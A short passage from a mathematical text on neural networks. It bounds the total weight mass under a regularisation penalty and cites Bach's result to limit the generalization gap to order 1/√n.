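$$2(d+1)+\frac2\lambda\sum_{i=1}^ny_i^2 .$$

If $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $n$, as it does when the loss is an average with a fixed penalty, this stays bounded for labels of bounded size. The proof bounds the average squared weight of the neurons, and therefore the total mass. Bach's result then limits the gap between training and test error to order $1/\sqrt n$ for bounded inputs and a suitable loss, however many directions the neurons use.
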